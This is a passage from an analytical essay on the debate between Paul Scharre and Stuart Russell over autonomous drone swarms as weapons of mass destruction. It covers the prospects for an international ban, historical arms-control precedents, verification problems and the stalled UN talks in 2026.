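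The attacks have continued, and some have been much deadlier. In October 2023 drones struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in the Syrian city of Homs and killed at least 80 people. Nobody claimed responsibility, and the government blamed foreign-backed armed groups. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. These attacks fit Scharre's forecast of growing harm from non-state groups. Neither depended on a swarm of autonomous micro-drones, and the death toll in Homs was similar to that of a large conventional bombing.

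Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 gives some idea of how much organisation a larger operation takes. President Zelensky said it used 117 drones, each with its own operator, and took more than eighteen months to prepare. Ukraine also had a professional intelligence service, a wartime drone industry and many experienced pilots, which hardly any terrorist group has. As Russell's argument about scalability implies, autonomy would have removed the need for 117 operators, but Ukraine would still have had to get the drones into place undetected. The comparison probably exaggerates the difficulty for terrorists, because a crowd is a much easier target than a distant air base.

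In a more recent interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that a shift to swarming warfare was likely "over the next several decades". He was speaking of armies, and terrorist groups would presumably adopt swarms later.

### What makes a weapon one of mass destruction?

Some of the disagreement comes from different tests for what counts as a weapon of mass destruction. Russell's test is scalability. A million autonomous drones qualify, but a million Kalashnikovs do not because, as the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) points out, they need a million soldiers to carry them. Aguirre's test is whether one person using the weapon can directly cause many deaths without an organisation like an army behind them. Both tests are about the kind of weapon, so a drone could pass before anyone had built it in large numbers.

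Kallenborn looks for two properties that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons share: they do great harm, and their users cannot control it. Wind can blow a chemical agent onto civilians. With 10,000 drones, an error rate of 1 percent would mean 100 attacks on the wrong targets, and in a true swarm one drone could pass its mistake on to all the others. If the film's drone worked as advertised, it would pass Russell's test but meet only the first part of Kallenborn's, because it would kill exactly the people its owner chose.

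Scharre was asking how large an attack non-state groups could carry out. He could therefore accept that autonomous drones are scalable and still deny that a terrorist group with fifty of them has a weapon of mass destruction. Russell could likewise be right about the kind of weapon these drones are, even if no terrorist ever gets enough of them to kill on a mass scale. American criminal law sets a much lower threshold for a weapon of mass destruction than Scharre or Russell and his colleagues do. Kallenborn noted that the FBI counts explosives as weapons of mass destruction when terrorists use them, and by that standard a single armed drone might qualify.

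Kallenborn favoured calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction partly because states already have laws to keep such weapons from terrorists and could extend them to swarms. Russell had met a lot of resistance to the label, possibly because of the legal consequences of widening the definition. Kallenborn thought people were wary of the term because it had been abused politically, as in the argument for invading Iraq.

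### Small states

In 2020, a sceptic commenting on Aguirre's post argued that making hundreds of thousands of killing machines would be a major industrial undertaking, beyond any non-state group. The sceptic also thought it unrealistic to imagine an army building them and then losing them to terrorists, and added that three years after the film, nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones.

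The reply is apparently by Aguirre, since its writer calls the post "my piece". The writer cited the Turkish Kargu as evidence that companies were developing weapons of this kind, but agreed that for attacks with more than a thousand casualties, small states that made or bought the drones were a "far greater risk" than a terrorist group acting on its own. If Aguirre was the writer, one of the four people who had answered Scharre in 2018 had come close to Scharre's view of what terrorists could do by themselves.

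The weapon would still be dangerous in the hands of a small state, which could place large orders openly, store the drones for years and train people to use them. It could also buy them from abroad. Russell and his colleagues noted in their reply that China and Turkey were already exporting drones to regions in conflict. A government that used the drones against an ethnic minority in its own country would not have to hide them from the police.

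Russell and colleagues also argued that weapons can pass from states to more dangerous owners. They cited transfers from Syria to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet republics secure and dismantle their weapons of mass destruction. Syria's transfers are good evidence that a government may arm a militia on purpose, which guarding arsenals cannot prevent. The Nunn-Lugar programme fits the argument less well, because governments recognised the risk of leakage and spent heavily to reduce it. But they could count warheads and keep them in a limited number of guarded places, which would be much harder with millions of small drones.

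## Would a ban on autonomous weapons reduce the danger?

Scharre had doubts about a ban before the film came out. In September 2017, a month after the heads of more than 100 robotics and AI companies warned the UN about autonomous weapons, he explained his doubts in *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'*, published by the World Economic Forum. In December he applied the same doubts to the film.

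### Scharre's objections

Scharre argued that a ban would not stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude weapons. Crowder (2018), in *Don't fear the robopocalypse*, interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January, two weeks before Russell and his colleagues replied. In the extracts reprinted in Slashdot's *'Don't Fear the Robopocalypse'*, Scharre said that a reasonably competent programmer could build a crude autonomous weapon in a garage. The idea of a regime that kept the technology out of people's hands seemed to him "really naive and not very realistic". He expected that at least terrorists and rogue regimes would use such weapons.

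Scharre told Crowder that whether nations would use autonomous weapons on a large scale was "more of an open question". A treaty mainly affects governments, so it has the most bearing on this question. Scharre wanted people to stay involved in decisions to kill as far as feasible, but admitted that he did not know what this would look like in practice.

Scharre also doubted that a ban would cover the film's drones, because they are fairly discriminate, which in the laws of war means that their users can aim them at soldiers and keep them away from civilians. The CCW restricts weapons that are excessively injurious or indiscriminate, and a drone that kills one chosen person with a few grams of explosive is arguably neither. This is a good objection to a treaty that bans only indiscriminate weapons, but it doesn't apply to one that bans any weapon that picks its own human targets.

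Russell came to share part of this view. In his 2022 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he called the campaigners' early focus on accidental killing a strategic mistake. He worries about a weapon that does exactly what its owner intends. He wrote that someone could program a swarm to kill all the males aged 12 to 60 in a city, or every member of a religious group.

Such a massacre would already be a crime, so some governments conclude that a new treaty would add nothing. Scharre explained the usual answer in the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020). Armies could lawfully lay landmines if they marked the minefields and recorded their locations. But many armies scattered mines from the air, and millions remained in the ground after the wars. Campaigners therefore sought to ban landmines altogether. Scharre called the same argument about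 autonomous weapons "pretty reasonable and defensible", though he did not adopt it.

### Why some bans have held

Russell and his three co-authors replied that Scharre's pessimism about a ban conflicted with history. Toby Walsh had made a similar case in The Conversation in 2015, in reply to the philosopher Jai Galliott, who wanted armies to welcome offensive autonomous weapons. The 1995 protocol to the CCW, which bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, is a good example for their side because it has worked very well.

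In *Army of None*, Scharre describes earlier bans that failed, including the medieval Church's attempt to outlaw the crossbow and the 20th-century limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities, which broke down in wartime. He concludes that a ban's success depends mostly on how horrible people think the weapon is, how useful it is to armies, and how many countries have to cooperate. A ban has a good chance if the weapon is horrible but only slightly useful, but armies will keep a weapon that wins battles, however horrible it is. Clear rules also last better than complicated ones. Scharre cites the economist Thomas Schelling's point that "no gas" is a rule both sides can understand, while "some gas" leaves them arguing about how much and where.

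By these standards, a ban on all autonomous weapons looks unpromising. They may be very useful, dozens of countries could make them, and people still disagree about what counts as autonomous. A ban on small drones that hunt people has better prospects, because the weapon is more repellent and armies need it less. History therefore supports Russell and his colleagues in thinking that weapons bans can work, but it gives much less reason to expect success from a ban on all autonomous weapons.

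Scharre also thought a rule worded around the drones of 2020 could go out of date. He told the Future of Life Institute that an early ban on poison gas covered only gas fired in artillery shells, and that the Germans got round it in the First World War by releasing gas from canisters on the ground. He preferred to start by asking which decisions in war people should always make themselves.

Russell and his colleagues also argued that an unregulated arms race would not make anyone safer. Scharre largely agrees about the lack of regulation, and told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that having no international rules was "dangerous". But he denied that there was an arms race, which scholars define as abnormally high military spending driven by competition between two countries. He cited a Bloomberg estimate that AI accounted for about 1 percent of the American defence budget. That figure is weak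 evidence about cheap drones, though, which Russia and Ukraine have been making by the million in direct competition with each other.

### Factories and garages

Russell wanted to stop mass production rather than prototypes, so he proposed a treaty with inspections like those for chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, governments must declare plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors visit the plants to check the declarations. For drones, inspectors would presumably visit large factories and track bulk orders of parts such as motors and onboard computers.

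A treaty limiting the number of drones would answer much of Scharre's objection about terrorists, because he and Russell had different dangers in mind. Scharre was right that inspectors will not find a student with a dozen hobby drones. But a treaty that kept anyone from acquiring more than 10,000 would cut the deaths in Russell's scenario of ten million drones from hundreds of thousands to hundreds, even if it did not stop any garage workshops. It would also leave armies with fewer drones to lose or pass on to a militia.

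The treaty would not prevent those smaller attacks. It would also be of little use against a large producer, such as Russia, that refused to join, because that country could still make and sell autonomous drones.

A treaty might also not cover a government's use of the weapons on its own people. Scharre told the Future of Life Institute that such use was a "very valid concern", because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their fellow citizens and machines would not. The CCW covers armed conflict but not ordinary policing. A ban on production would close that gap, but a ban on use in war would not.

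### Chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines

The chemical weapons ban is the closest model for Russell's plan, and member states had destroyed all their declared stocks by 2023. Syria joined in 2013, but its forces went on using chemical weapons. Nearly every other government has given them up, so Robert J. Marks overstates the case in Mind Matters when he takes Syria as evidence that treaties are "only of use among the honorable". But gas was fairly easy to give up, because it drifts with the wind and troops with masks can survive it. An army at war would find it far harder to give up small drones, which cause most of the casualties in Ukraine.

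Russell uses biological weapons as a precedent to appeal to national self-interest. Nixon gave them up partly because they were cheap enough to proliferate, and Britain helped to start the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. The parallel with cheap drones is strong. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining. This supports Russell's demand for inspections, and it also suggests that a major power may secretly break a ban that lacks them.

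Landmines resemble autonomous drones in that the person who lays a mine does not choose its victim. Russell noted that the campaign against landmines began with six nongovernmental organisations and succeeded outside the UN. The resulting 1997 treaty never included the United States, Russia or China. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries had looked at mines "quite differently" since Russia invaded Ukraine. The treaty persuaded many countries to stop using a weapon they had relied on, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all close to Russia, left it when they felt threatened.

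In late 2019, Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they considered a ban that would apply only to weapons below a certain weight and explosive charge. Russell compares it to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams and still roughly holds. Such a ban would rule out swarms of tiny drones while allowing the major powers to keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft.

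A ban on only small autonomous weapons would need a carefully set limit on explosive payload. The film's drone carries a few grams of explosive, but the Turkish Kargu, which can also kill people, carries about 1.4 kilograms, so a 400-gram limit would not cover it. Russell's other worries included that manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit and that a black market would probably appear. Such a ban would also mean accepting that machines above the size limit may decide whom to kill.

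### What could an inspector check?

A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than a ban on chemical weapons. A chemical remains the same substance after inspectors leave, but somebody can make a piloted drone autonomous by installing new software, which may take minutes. Inspectors also cannot weigh or count autonomy, which Scharre said in 2020 "is not really a technology" but an attribute of a machine, namely how much freedom people give it.

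A drone's hardware can suggest whether it is autonomous. One with a powerful onboard computer and no radio receiver or optical fibre is probably not meant for a pilot. The number of drones may also be a clue. An analyst writing for Brookings, a think tank in Washington, points out that no human could control 10,000 drones without help from AI. But a large stock proves little, because a pilot in Ukraine may use up hundreds of drones, one after another. Equipment for launching thousands at once would be much more suspicious.

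A treaty could also require a physical difference between piloted and autonomous drones. The explosive in every piloted drone would go off only on a signal from the operator, sent through a circuit that the onboard computer cannot access. An inspector could open a few drones from each batch and check the wiring. But these drones would often fail, because jamming may have cut off the operator by the end of the flight. Armies increasingly want software that can finish the attack alone.

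Inspections would therefore work best against a large programme that had to build, test and store weapons over several years. They would work much less well against a country that already had a million piloted drones and wanted to convert them in a crisis. Russell's plan could make a secret arsenal harder to build, but it could not stop a country from suddenly changing its drones' software.

### The talks in 2026

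More governments support new rules than in 2017, when 22 wanted a ban. By November 2026 more than 100 were asking for a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Not all of them want a complete ban. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

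The CCW's member states failed to agree to negotiate legally binding rules on autonomous weapons at their review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November. All 128 states have to agree, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The states decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Experts will continue drafting it until 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*. Tegmark, who had helped to write the reply to Scharre, called the result an "empty agreement".

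Russell predicted in 2022 that the effort to ban autonomous weapons would have to move to the UN General Assembly, where one country cannot block a decision. His example was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 1996 after talks elsewhere had stalled. In December 2024 the Assembly voted by 166 to 3 to hold consultations on autonomous weapons, which took place in New York the following May. A majority of the Assembly could start treaty negotiations over Russia's objections. The Assembly could also adopt a treaty without the major military powers, but it cannot make them join. The test-ban treaty is still not in force because several of the countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

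### What Scharre and Russell propose

Russell still preferred a total ban in his 2022 essay because a simple moral rule is easier to defend than a size limit, but he thought a limited ban on small anti-personnel weapons would be "better than nothing". He was also trying to get professional bodies to take a position, including the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which has 400,000 members.

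Scharre thinks a total ban is "just not realistic", because no major military power supports one. In the Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, he said that the most effective agreement is one that states actually keep. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near one another, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea. He also wants people to keep control of nuclear weapons and countries to test autonomous weapons more thoroughly. These measures would make an accidental war less likely, but they have little to do with the mass killings in the film.

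Scharre also said that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as opposed to tanks, ships or radars, was "worth exploring". A tank's crew can climb out and run away, he said, but "you can't stop being a person". He and Russell, with five other researchers, had already proposed a temporary moratorium on anti-personnel autonomous weapons in IEEE Spectrum in October 2019. Such a ban would cover the film's drone however well it distinguished between targets, which removes one of Scharre's original objections. He thought armies could accept it more easily than a total ban, because they need autonomy less when attacking people. But he acknowledged that heavy jamming in Ukraine was giving armies a military reason to want these weapons.
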